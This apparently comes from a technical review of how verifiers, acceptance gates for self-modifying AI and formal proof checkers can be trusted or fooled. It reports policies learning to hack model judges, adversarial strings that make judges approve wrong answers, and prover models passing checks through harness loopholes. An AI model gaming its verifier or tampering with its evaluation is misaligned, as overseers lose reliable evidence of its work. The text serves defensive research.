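The 3/*n* rule is valid again once training stops, because the policy no longer changes. The most efficient test is to draw new questions, collect outputs that the verifier accepts and have an oracle check them. If the oracle finds no mistakes in 300 independent accepted outputs, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the outputs the verifier accepts from this policy are wrong. The result applies only to that policy and that kind of question, so further training would require a new test.

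During training, a developer can take measurements from outputs the policy already produces. Egashira and colleagues calculated the oracle reward and both error rates from the 256 training outputs at each step, and never repeated a question. When the oracle is a person or a costly model instead of a program, a developer can check a random sample at intervals, as Huang and colleagues did.

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies of RLVR. Its main measurements would also help a developer decide whether to trust a training run:

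| What to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training | Whether the errors changed as the policy did |
| Whether errors are random or systematic | Whether they are likely to average out |
| Attacks on model-based verifiers | Flaws that the policy has not yet found |
| Oracle reward beside verifier reward, for the best and final checkpoints | Whether higher reward still means better work |
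| Success with several attempts as well as one | Whether the policy has lost rarer solutions |
| Repeated runs, several model families, and runs with random or format-only rewards | Whether the improvement came from the verifier's judgement |

The protocol also asks for the verifier's exact version and settings, since different settings of the same program can disagree on many answers.

Attacks can reveal flaws that ordinary sampling would almost never find. Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that would make a judge approve wrong answers. The strings pushed false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper bound on the danger, because a policy may never write such strings. More realistic additions to an answer produced false-positive rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama models and at most 23%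 on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

A failed attack is weaker evidence about a verifier's robustness than a successful one. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model that scores reasoning steps resisted attacks guided by its own gradients, but a policy still learned to hack it during reinforcement learning by searching in a way that the attackers had not.

The oracle needs checking too. *Mining or Synthesis?* reports that when language models re-marked answers a verifier had accepted, they found fewer mistakes than human experts did. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that trained against reasoning judges and learned to write answers that earned undeservedly high scores from the separate "gold" judge meant to measure their true quality. One reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark this way. If the oracle is a model, people can mark a small sample to check whether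 its scores still track the quality of the work.

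## Can the risk stay bounded over a long series of self-modifications?

Developers can keep the risk of ever adopting a useless or harmful change below a fixed limit, even over an unlimited series of self-modifications. To do so, they must demand stronger evidence for each successive change, which requires more testing and leads them to reject some real improvements. The limit covers only errors that arise from testing on a finite sample. If the verifier systematically misgrades outputs, more testing increases confidence in the wrong changes.

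### Why a fixed error rate accumulates

An AI system can modify itself by changing its weights, or the prompts, tools and code around them. An acceptance gate is the rule for deciding whether to adopt a proposed change. It compares the candidate (the changed system) with the incumbent (the version in use). Most self-modifying systems use a greedy gate, which adopts the candidate if it scores higher on a small test set.

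If a stricter gate adopts only 5% of useless candidates and its errors are independent, it has about a 51% chance of adopting at least one after testing 14 of them, and a 99.4% chance after testing 100.

Greedy gates do much worse. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small Qwen models that revised their own prompts. The gate reused the same 40 questions to judge changes, and a separate set of 120 questions was used to audit its decisions. When no real improvement was available, the greedy gate still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. The audit found that 72% to 100% of these changes brought no improvement, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

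ZayxShawn's alternative treats each comparison as a series of bets:

1. The candidate and the incumbent answer the same questions. The gate ignores questions that both get right or both get wrong.
2. The gate starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 when only the candidate is right and by 0.5 when only the incumbent is right.
3. If the stake reaches 20, the gate adopts the candidate. If the questions run out first, it keeps the incumbent.

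If the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the average stake never exceeds 1. The chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the gate checks the results. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, but one loss raises the requirement to ten wins. When ZayxShawn hid one real improvement among noisy proposals, this gate adopted only that improvement, whereas 30% to 42% of the greedy gate's choices were false. But the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so errors can still accumulate over a long run.

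Models that make these decisions themselves do not seem to allow for chance. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models adopted changes based on a single test conversation. A blind judge compared GPT-4o's versions before and after a change at 20 points in a 101-round run, and could not tell the two versions apart in any of the comparisons. For GPT-5.1, the judge rated the changed version worse than the earlier one more often than better.

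### From proofs to statistical certificates

Schmidhuber proposed the strictest gate in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. The proof guarantees this if the machine's axioms are consistent. The machine may even change its own goal if it can prove that the change is better by the old goal.

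However, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and it needs axioms that describe its hardware, environment and rewards. Nobody can write such axioms for the effect of a new learning rate on a neural network, so developers have to rely on tests.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical certificate. Their gate works as follows:

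1. The system proposes changes and screens them on development data.
2. The developers freeze one candidate, the incumbent, the score and the test procedure.
3. Before seeing any results, the gate sets aside an error allowance *α*<sub>k</sub> for this attempt, the *k*-th so far.
4. It tests both versions on freshly drawn examples. It adopts the candidate only if a candidate that was no improvement would pass with probability at most *α*<sub>k</sub>.
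5. It records the allowance as spent, even if the candidate failed.

The allowances shrink so that they never add up to more than a total budget *δ*. One suitable schedule is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

This keeps the total risk below *δ*. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events depend on each other. The probability of ever adopting a non-improving candidate is therefore at most the sum of the allowances. The allowance for attempt *k* equals *δ* × (1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1)), so when the allowances are added, everything cancels except the first and last terms. After *K* attempts the sum is *δ* × (1 − 1/(*K* + 1)), which is always less than *δ*. With *δ* = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every change the gate adopts is a true improvement in the score.

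### What the certificates cost

The price of this guarantee is more testing. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that a simple test accepts a candidate whose true gain is *μ* with probability at least 1 − *β* if the number of paired tests exceeds

$$n = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

For a gain of 2 percentage points, a 90% chance of acceptance and a budget of 0.05, this gives:

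| Attempt | Error allowance | Paired tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 59,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 92,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 126,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 158,000 |

The number of attempts has little effect on how many tests are needed, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the allowance. The size of the gain matters far more. Halving it to 1 point quadruples the number of tests, to about 236,000 at the first attempt. This is a serious problem for a mature system, whose remaining improvements are mostly small.

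The formula is conservative because it allows for the greatest possible variation in scores. If the two versions disagree on 10% of questions, a test that counts the disagreements needs roughly 2,600 questions at the first attempt and 5,300 at the tenth. Even so, every attempt requires a newly drawn set of questions with trustworthy grades.

Wu and colleagues tried the gate on a program that estimates integrals, where they knew the true effect of every change. Each of 2,000 runs had 40 rounds of proposed settings. The table shows the results at the looser of two accuracy requirements:

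| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight screening tests only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 5% limit per decision | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Shrinking budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The shrinking budget did no better than a fixed 5% limit here. Under the tighter accuracy requirement, even the eight screening tests produced no false acceptances, so the extra testing could not reduce them further.

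In simulations with a mix of helpful, useless and harmful changes, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance to between 0.15% and 0.20%, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under the fixed limit. But almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and the systems ended up slightly worse because the gate also rejected more improvements. With at most 512 tests per attempt, the chance of accepting a modest improvement fell from 29% at a 5% allowance to under 5% at the tenth attempt's allowance. No test limited to 512 observations could have raised that chance above 15% at the tenth attempt's allowance.

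The researchers also ran the gate on an image classifier, with 25,000 paired tests per attempt. The first candidate gained 11.9 points and passed. The second scored 0.4 points better on development data but showed no gain on fresh draws, so the gate kept the incumbent. This shows that the procedure works in practice, but two attempts are too few to measure how often it errs over a long series.

### Limiting the share of bad updates

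A developer may accept a few bad updates if most are good. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a gate called TRUST that provides this weaker guarantee. It limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted updates that lower the true score by at least a chosen tolerance. In the paper's experiments, the limit was 30% and the tolerance was 10 points.

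Limiting the share of accepted updates that are bad lets the gate become more lenient as it accepts more. After four acceptances, one more bad update would be at most a fifth of the total, so TRUST counts only a fifth of the next test's error allowance against its budget. If the 30% budget is spread evenly over 30 rounds, each round can use 1 percentage point, which makes the allowance after four acceptances 5%. Under Wu and colleagues' schedule with *δ* = 0.05, the allowance at the thirtieth attempt is about 0.005%, regardless of earlier results. The expected share of bad updates cannot exceed the total counted against TRUST's budget, which is never more than 30%. A language model allocates more of the budget to promising candidates, but the guarantee holds even if the allocation is poor.

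The tolerance also reduces the number of tests needed. A candidate passes if there is enough evidence that it is less than 10 points worse than the incumbent. A candidate that is truly 5 points better is 15 points above that threshold, and detecting a 15-point difference takes about a ninth as many tests as detecting a 5-point one.

Gao and colleagues compared the gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two models and 30 rounds per run. Averaged over the six combinations, the results were:

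| Gate | Gain (points) | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

The row for the Statistical Gödel Machine shows the better of two versions, which accepted a total of three updates across its runs, while the other accepted none. Both had too little data, since the validation set contained only 200 tasks. By Wu and colleagues' formula, a simple test on 200 tasks requires an observed gain of more than 19 points at the first attempt and more than 28 at the tenth.

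TRUST had a small advantage over the greedy gate in final performance, though the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. They differed more in stability, with the greedy gate's worst decline during a run averaging 5 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. PACE had an even lower error share than TRUST but accepted fewer improvements.

These results are much better than TRUST's guarantee, which would allow serious decline. Five updates that each lowered the score by 9 points would lower it by 45 points in total, yet none would count as unacceptable. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study of medical software in which Jean Feng, Emerson and Simon call this kind of gradual loss bio-creep. A limit on the share of bad updates also protects poorly against rare catastrophes, because one dangerous update in 50 is a share of only 2%.

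TRUST also reuses its validation tasks, which the system can gradually overfit. Its guarantee assumes that an unacceptable candidate still scores at least 8 points below the incumbent, on average, on tasks the gate has used before. Gao and colleagues offer no way to check this assumption from data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proposes limiting the system's capacity, roughly the variety of patterns it could fit, and requiring improvement on validation data. The paper proves that if self-modification can increase capacity without limit, changes that look useful can leave a system unable to learn tasks it could learn before.

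### An impossibility argument for classifiers

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that many gates cannot combine bounded risk with endless improvement. The argument concerns classifiers, which sort changes into safe and unsafe using a fixed set of measurements. Let *f*<sub>n</sub> be the share of unsafe changes that the gate would accept at step *n*, and *t*<sub>n</sub> the share of safe changes it would accept. Scrivens asks for both

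$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} f_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} t_n = \infty$$

The first condition keeps the total risk finite, and the second lets the system keep improving. The proof that a classifier cannot meet both has three steps:

1. If safe and unsafe changes produce overlapping measurements, a gate cannot accept safe changes without also accepting some unsafe ones. This gives the limit *t*<sub>n</sub> ≤ *C* × *f*<sub>n</sub><sup>b</sup>, where *C* and *b* depend on the overlap and *b* is below 1.
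2. Suppose the developers reduce *f*<sub>n</sub> according to a power law, such as 1/*n*². If *b* is 0.75, then *t*<sub>n</sub> is at most *C*/*n*<sup>1.5</sup>.
3. Over infinitely many steps, these values add up to at most about 2.6*C*. The gate therefore accepts only a finite number of improvements on average, and then the system stops changing.

The result depends on *f*<sub>n</sub> following a power law. If *f*<sub>n</sub> shrinks more slowly, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), the total risk is still finite but the gate may be able to accept improvements forever. Scrivens therefore adds a limit for any finite number of steps. Suppose the measurements of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, and the values of *f*<sub>n</sub> add up to 1. Out of a million safe changes, the best classifier would accept about 87, while a gate that could prove half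 of them safe would accept 500,000.

The contrast is this large because the classifier never gets better information. If its measurement is an average of independent tests, running 16 times as many tests per change would move the centres four standard deviations apart and, by the same formula, raise the limit from 87 to about 226,000. The schedule in Statistical Gödel Machines is also a power law, but that gate can keep accepting 2-point gains because it runs more tests with each attempt. Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for their own approach, in which the expected number of acceptances is finite if the strength of the evidence from each attempt is capped. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against relying on a fixed test suite forever, but it does not rule out gates that collect more evidence over time.

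Scrivens also tested 18 classifiers as gates for a small neural network that steers a simulated robot. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) reports that all of them failed. Five standard classifiers accepted so many unsafe changes that their false-positive rates added up to between 41 and 60 over 200 steps. However, most of the gates kept a fixed threshold, so the experiment mainly confirms that a constant error rate accumulates. The classifiers also received only the network's parameters, or summaries of them, and no data on the robot's behavior. In three other simulated robots, such measurements differed between safe and unsafe networks by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

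### Does closeness to a safe model certify safety?

Scrivens proposes to escape the theorem by certifying a region around a model already known to be safe. Let *m* be the model's safety margin, such as the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle. Let *L* be the most that this distance can change per unit of change in the parameters. Any model within a distance of

$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

from the safe one must also avoid the obstacles. In the robot experiment, the margin was 0.326 and *L* was 44.57, so the radius was 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe.

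The comparison with the classifiers was uneven, because these changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had judged. Had they been as large, the gate would have accepted fewer than one in a million. To move further, the system can repeat the full safety check near the edge of the region and certify a new region there. Moving through ten regions in a row improved the robot's performance by about 10%, but in one run the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050.

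The region does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem assumes that safe and unsafe models overlap, and the region contains no unsafe models. A classifier that measured distance from the safe model would make the same decisions, so the advantage comes from the proof about the region rather than from a different kind of gate.

Such proofs quickly become impractical. For a controller with 17,408 parameters, the provable radius was about 770 times smaller than one estimated from samples. But the estimates can be wrong. In one of five runs with a robot arm among obstacles, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks.

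For language models, the main difficulty is defining the margin. Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and estimated *L* from samples. The gate accepted 158 steps because they were close to the last checked model. The other 42 triggered a safety test with ten prompts, which the model always passed. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the gate accepted 151 steps, but the model failed 20 of the 49 safety tests and was still unsafe at the end. The first test had been too easy, and a certificate based on it would have missed the same failures in every nearby model.

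Other research also suggests that small changes can undo safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes "safety basins", regions of parameter space where a model stays safe, with safety collapsing abruptly at the edges. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that fine-tuning can degrade safety even close to the original parameters, because safe behaviour depends on a few highly sensitive directions. According to *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), even rounding a model's parameters to save memory may weaken its safety behaviour. A small change in parameters is therefore reassuring only if someone has shown how fast the relevant behaviour can change as the parameters do.

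*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) defines an update method as safe if it keeps a chosen measure of behaviour within a limit, whatever the training data. No method can satisfy this definition if the original model exceeds the limit. Otherwise, a method that never changes the model satisfies it trivially.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive systems while avoiding all errors, recognizing every safe system and finishing in a practical amount of time. Any general method therefore has to give up at least one of these. Certified regions give up completeness by rejecting most safe models, while statistical certificates allow a small risk of error.

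### What the guarantees assume about the verifier

A statistical certificate shows that a candidate will get a higher average score on a particular distribution of tests. Whether the candidate is a better system depends on how well the score measures usefulness. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which studies changes to the software around a model, extends its guarantees from reward to usefulness only if developers can bound the difference between the two.

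Random verifier errors only increase the number of tests needed. If the verifier's Youden's index is 0.7, a true gain of 2 points appears as 1.4 points, and the first attempt requires 121,000 tests instead of 59,000.

Systematic errors can defeat the gate completely. In the earlier hackable-verifier example, a policy that was never right scored 0.6, while one that was right half the time scored 0.5. If the first were the candidate and the second the incumbent, about 2,400 tests would give the candidate at least a 90% chance of adoption, and more tests would make adoption nearly certain. The error budget would not prevent this, because the candidate's score really is higher. A system could adopt many such changes without a single false acceptance as Wu and colleagues define it.

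An average score can also hide rare but serious accidents. A candidate that gains 2 points on ordinary tasks but causes one such accident per million tasks would pass, and Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit these losses.

The candidate must also be unable to alter the evaluation. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the test data, the certificate code and the record of used allowances in a protected layer that the system cannot modify. The record is as important as the test because if a developer restarted a 5% budget every month, the allowances could add up to 60% in a year. A Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher because its proof has to cover the consequences, but a statistical certificate for a new model does not cover a new evaluator. Each improvement to the verifier therefore needs its own justification.

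This separation is hard to maintain when a system produces its own training data and tests. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that standard guarantees then no longer apply, although their conclusions may still hold. Sengupta's coding agent writes its own tests from a bug report, and a test counts only if the unrepaired code fails it. A hidden set of tests measures the final result but never guides the agent's search. The design also includes a gate, based on Statistical Gödel Machines, for changes to the agent's own software, but Sengupta left it out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

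## Do formal proof checkers remove the problem?

Proof checkers remove the problem for claims that someone has stated correctly in a formal language. A sound checker accepts no invalid proof, regardless of its length or source. But a checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what its author intended, and most goals for AI systems have no agreed formal statement.

### How a proof checker works

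A formal proof is detailed enough for a computer to check every step against the rules of logic. In Lean, the process has three stages:

1. A person or a model writes a statement and a proof. The proof can call tactics, which are programs that search for missing steps.
2. Lean expands the proof until it contains every step.
3. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one.

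For example, if one line proves "*p* implies *q*" and another proves *p*, the rules allow the conclusion *q*. The kernel checks that the second line proves exactly the *p* that the first one needs, regardless of how the author found the two lines. Because the kernel checks every step, including those from a faulty tactic or a dishonest model, users need to trust the kernel but not the prover. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a project to verify Lean's kernel, reports that the designers kept it small partly because complicated kernels had caused errors in an older system, Coq.

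A kernel that accepts no invalid proofs has a precision of 100% even if only one attempt in a million succeeds. This is valuable for self-training on hard problems, where even a low false-positive rate can ruin precision.

Proof checkers also make very long proofs usable. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was generated in 11 days and has 13 million lines, more than anyone could review by reading.

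### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It has 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

The certification covered everything a user still has to trust:

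| What must be right | What could go wrong | Check on this proof |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | The code proves a different theorem | Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement, and two programs confirmed that the proof matches it |
| Axioms | An extra axiom assumes the conclusion | The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Build environment | Code in the proof files tampers with the check | Checkers read an exported copy that cannot run code |
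| Kernel | A bug lets an invalid step through | Several independently written kernels accepted the proof |

The statement was the easiest part to trust. It is two lines of code stating that every zero of the zeta function, except −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

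Checking took far less effort than finding the proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a kernel called nanoda accepted the full export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another kernel, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads.

Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision and proved that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that bugs in the compiler that builds con-leche could still cause errors. Its developers therefore made a second version in another programming language, since the same bug is unlikely to affect both compilers. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the guarantee still depends partly on that kernel.

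### Bugs in the checker

Gupta and Joshi cite a survey that presents RLVR as effectively free of reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. But in July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain type definitions. An invalid expression hidden there could make any statement provable.

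The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which did check that part but had an unrelated bug elsewhere. According to a release note from Lean (2026), the flaw also affected comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example. According to another note from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin had found a different kernel bug days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, but comparator blocked that one.

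Experts disagree on what the Collatz case shows about independent checkers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a blog post by a developer of rival proof systems, argues that Lean's kernel does too much. The developer knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. De Moura considers the case evidence that independent checking works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. Both points can be true, because two checkers with unrelated bugs rarely fail on the same proof by accident, but someone who knows both bugs can build a proof that triggers them together.

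So far, models do not seem to seek out such bugs themselves. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports seeing no AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to. But models' invalid proofs have passed checks because of flaws in the surrounding software. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) identifies at least three invalid solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. The solutions used a command that suggests possible next steps. In older versions of Lean, this command could combine with another error to make Lean drop the theorem without reporting a failure, and the test software counted a run with no error message as a success.

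It is unclear whether the model had learned this trick or stumbled on it, but a perfect kernel would not have prevented it, because the kernel never received the theorem. The verifier in training is the whole system that turns Lean's output into a reward, and the kernel is only one part of it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe another loophole in that system. Many benchmarks mark an unsolved problem with a placeholder that Lean treats as an axiom, so a prover could cite the problem's own statement as a known fact.

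### A theorem that is provable because its statement is wrong

An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, contained a clear example of a specification gap between a formal statement and the intended one. The problem concerns an infinite word *W*, made of the letters a and b, that repeats with minimal period *N* > 2<sup>n</sup>. The task is to prove that at least *n* finite words have a certain property. The Lean version expressed "minimal" as follows:

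$$\text{for every natural number } N' < N,\quad W \text{ does not have period } N'$$

This makes the problem trivial:

1. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the condition includes *N*′ = 0.
2. A word has period 0 if shifting it by 0 places leaves it unchanged, which is true of every word.
3. The condition requires that *W* does not have period 0, so no word satisfies the theorem's assumptions.
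4. Contradictory assumptions imply anything. A prover can derive that *n* such words exist, or that 1 = 2, without examining any words.

The kernel is right to accept this proof. The formal theorem is true of every word that meets its assumptions, because there are none.

The same oversight about zero can also make a true theorem unprovable. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> never equals *c*<sup>n</sup> for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But if *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0, both sides are 0, so the formal statement is false.

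These two mistakes would affect training differently. If a statement is false, every attempt fails and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If the assumptions contradict each other, a policy that derives the contradiction earns full reward without solving the problem. The policy could also learn to look for contradictions in other problems, and exploits that carried over between problems were more dangerous in the experiments with model judges. No experiment here measured how many contradictory statements a training set must contain before a policy learns this habit.

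### How common wrong statements are

Mistakes in formal statements often survive expert review. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 published theorems that researchers translated into Lean by hand and then reviewed. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol later found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The paper also reports that Formal Conjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had needed 511 corrections by October 2026.

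Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks. They ran automatic checks on 13 released versions, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, a program could prove that the statement was defective, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other. More than half of the proven defects (208) were in ProverBench, where 199 findings concerned the use of axioms.

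The other findings are unconfirmed warnings. Many concern arithmetic that Lean defines in unexpected ways. For example, 2/0 equals 0, and 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers. A language model's review of warnings from ProverBench cut the number of findings from 427 to 277. Several of the 13 versions also contain the same problems, so dividing 4,833 by 10,000 would not give an error rate. However, the checks could not detect statements that are sound but differ from the original problem.

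Defects in the statements can raise or lower a model's score. The researchers corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two models that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Pass rates fell when the researchers corrected statements that had been too weak.

Provers can help find these defects. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports mistakes in 118 of the 371 problems in ProofNet, a benchmark of university mathematics. The researchers found them by having a model attempt the problems and looking for proofs that relied on a faulty statement, along with manual review and a search for counterexamples.

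A formal statement is hardest to check when it depends on many definitions. In 2026, an AI system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena reported no known claims that anyone had checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases, and described the proof itself as the best evidence that the statement was right. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would usually make such a theorem false. But as the CombiBench example shows, a proof is weak evidence if the statement might be trivial.

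Sometimes the formal theorem is not the paper's main theorem. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked the code could easily have assumed so.

### Proof checking as a training reward

A proof checker can replace the answer key in training if a model translates each problem into Lean. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, combined this with majority voting, which on its own can reward a popular wrong answer. Their method uses GRPO and works as follows:

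1. The policy answers a question eight times, and its most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. Language models translate the question and the candidate answer into a Lean statement and try to prove it.
3. If Lean accepts a proof, every output with the candidate answer earns a reward.
4. If not, a fallback rule slightly penalises the candidate and rewards the more popular of the remaining answers.

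They trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, code and general ability:

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Language-model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| Majority vote checked in Lean | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
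| Correct answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

The Lean check did about as well as an answer key for all three models, without human labels. It needed only one proof attempt per group of eight outputs.

The proofs account for only part of this result. When the researchers gave unproved candidates no reward instead of using the fallback rule, the average lead over majority voting fell from 2.1 points to 0.8. The fallback rule can also reward unproved answers. Suppose four outputs give answer A, three give B and one gives C, and Lean cannot confirm A. By the paper's formula, the outputs with B get an advantage of +0.84, those with A about −0.02, and the one with C −2.42, so the policy moves towards B whether or not B is correct.

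The small differences in the table may also be noise. In another test, the researchers rewarded the majority answer even when Lean could not confirm it. By their formula, this gives the same rewards as plain majority voting, yet the scores were 4.4 points lower for Qwen3-1.7B and 7.3 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B. Unless the two set-ups differed in some other way, results vary between runs by more than the 0.16 points that separate 35.40 from 35.56.

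The translation into Lean introduced many errors. Of the answers the Lean system accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for the language-model judge. The Lean system accepted 88.0% of correct answers, and the judge accepted 96.1%. If half of the candidates were correct, these figures would imply false-positive rates of about 16% for the Lean system and 31% for the judge. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the steps before the proof check, not to Lean's logic. For example, if the translation omits a condition from the question, a wrong answer may satisfy the formal version.

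A proof checker gives its full benefit in training only when the formal statements are reliable. If a model translates each problem into a formal statement, it becomes part of the verifier, and the policy may learn to exploit the translator's mistakes.

### From proving theorems to proving safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs to show that AI systems themselves are safe. The proposal has three parts:

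- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

If developers could formally verify every version of a self-improving system, risk would not build up across versions. A statistical certificate allows a small chance of error with each change, but a proof covers every case its assumptions describe.

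Compilers, which translate programs into code a computer can run, offer a small-scale test of this idea. Suppose someone proves that a compiler always produces code that gives the same outputs as the original program. A compiler is a program, so it can compile and speed up its own code. By the proof, the new compiler gives the same outputs as the old one, so it is also correct. The same argument applies to every later round. CakeML is a compiler that has such a proof and can compile itself.

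Even this proof has a specification gap, because it covers only whether the compiler's outputs are correct. If many customers send confidential programs to one compiler, it could satisfy the theorem and still reveal one customer's code to another through its response time. It could also leak information through its choice between two equally correct translations. Researchers can extend the specification to rule out such leaks, but only after someone has thought of them.

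Proofs about other software have the same limit. For example, a proof that a program can never crash with a memory error does not show that its results are correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took extensive revision to make the formal specification match the intended behaviour.

The main objection to extending this approach to AI behaviour is that most of the relevant goals have no agreed formal definition. "Does not deceive its users" is harder to define than "produces the same outputs" is for a compiler. A list of forbidden statements would not be enough, because a model can also deceive people by omitting facts or saying something true at a misleading moment. A world model would also have to predict how people respond. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same difficulty with the axioms about its environment.

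The record in mathematics suggests how hard this would be. Experts already agree on the precise meaning of a published theorem, yet 11 of the 50 reviewed translations from the *Annals* contained mistakes. Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that AI audits found those mistakes, and that a partial specification is still useful. For instance, a proof that a model cannot escape its sandbox would limit the damage it could do without requiring a definition of honesty. But it would not show that the model's research is sound or its answers truthful, so developers would still need other verifiers to train it on those tasks.

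## How can a verifier be made harder to game?

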